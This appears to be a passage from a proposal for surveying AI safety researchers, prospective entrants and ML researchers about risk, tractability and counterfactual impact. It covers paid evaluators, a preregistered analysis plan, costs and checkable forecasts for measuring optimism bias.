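The organizers would recruit 200 safety researchers, 200 people who had asked for advice about a safety career, and 100 machine-learning researchers. Career-advice organizations and introductory courses would collect the second group's estimates at first contact, and an outside team would repeat the questions a year later. The organizations and courses would also count everyone who made contact, so that the team could estimate the share who joined.

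Everyone would answer the same questions about a field of 1,100 people:

- What is the baseline risk?
- If that risk were 10 percent, how likely is it that doubling the field would lower it, raise it or leave it unchanged, and by how much? What if it were 50 percent?
- If an average new researcher had not joined, how much of their work would someone else have done?
- Where did each of these numbers come from?

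Respondents would also give a range for each number and rank several research areas other than their own, including some outside AI safety. They would report in broad categories their main source of income and the year they entered the field.

Separately, eight paid evaluators would write down their estimates, hear from safety researchers and critics, and then estimate again without seeing the survey results. The organizers would publish their analysis plan in advance and say what each outcome would suggest. If hearing both sides moved the evaluators' estimates most of the way toward the insiders', the insiders' knowledge would probably explain much of the gap between insider and outsider estimates. If the evaluators' estimates barely moved, the insiders' numbers would deserve less weight. The organizers would report corrected results for several priors and several assumptions about selection,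 since the survey couldn't show which were right.

Paying each respondent $100 and each evaluator $200 an hour for 80 hours would cost $178,000, about one ten-thousandth of what the field's donors expect to give in 2026.

The questionnaire should also include about 20 forecasts that the organizers could check within two years. For example, respondents could predict whether a published safety method will still work when another team tests it on a newer model, or whether a particular AI company will adopt it. If insiders were too optimistic about these outcomes, the organizers could compare this measured bias with the insiders' estimates of tractability. The bias might be larger for tractability, where nobody finds out that they were wrong.
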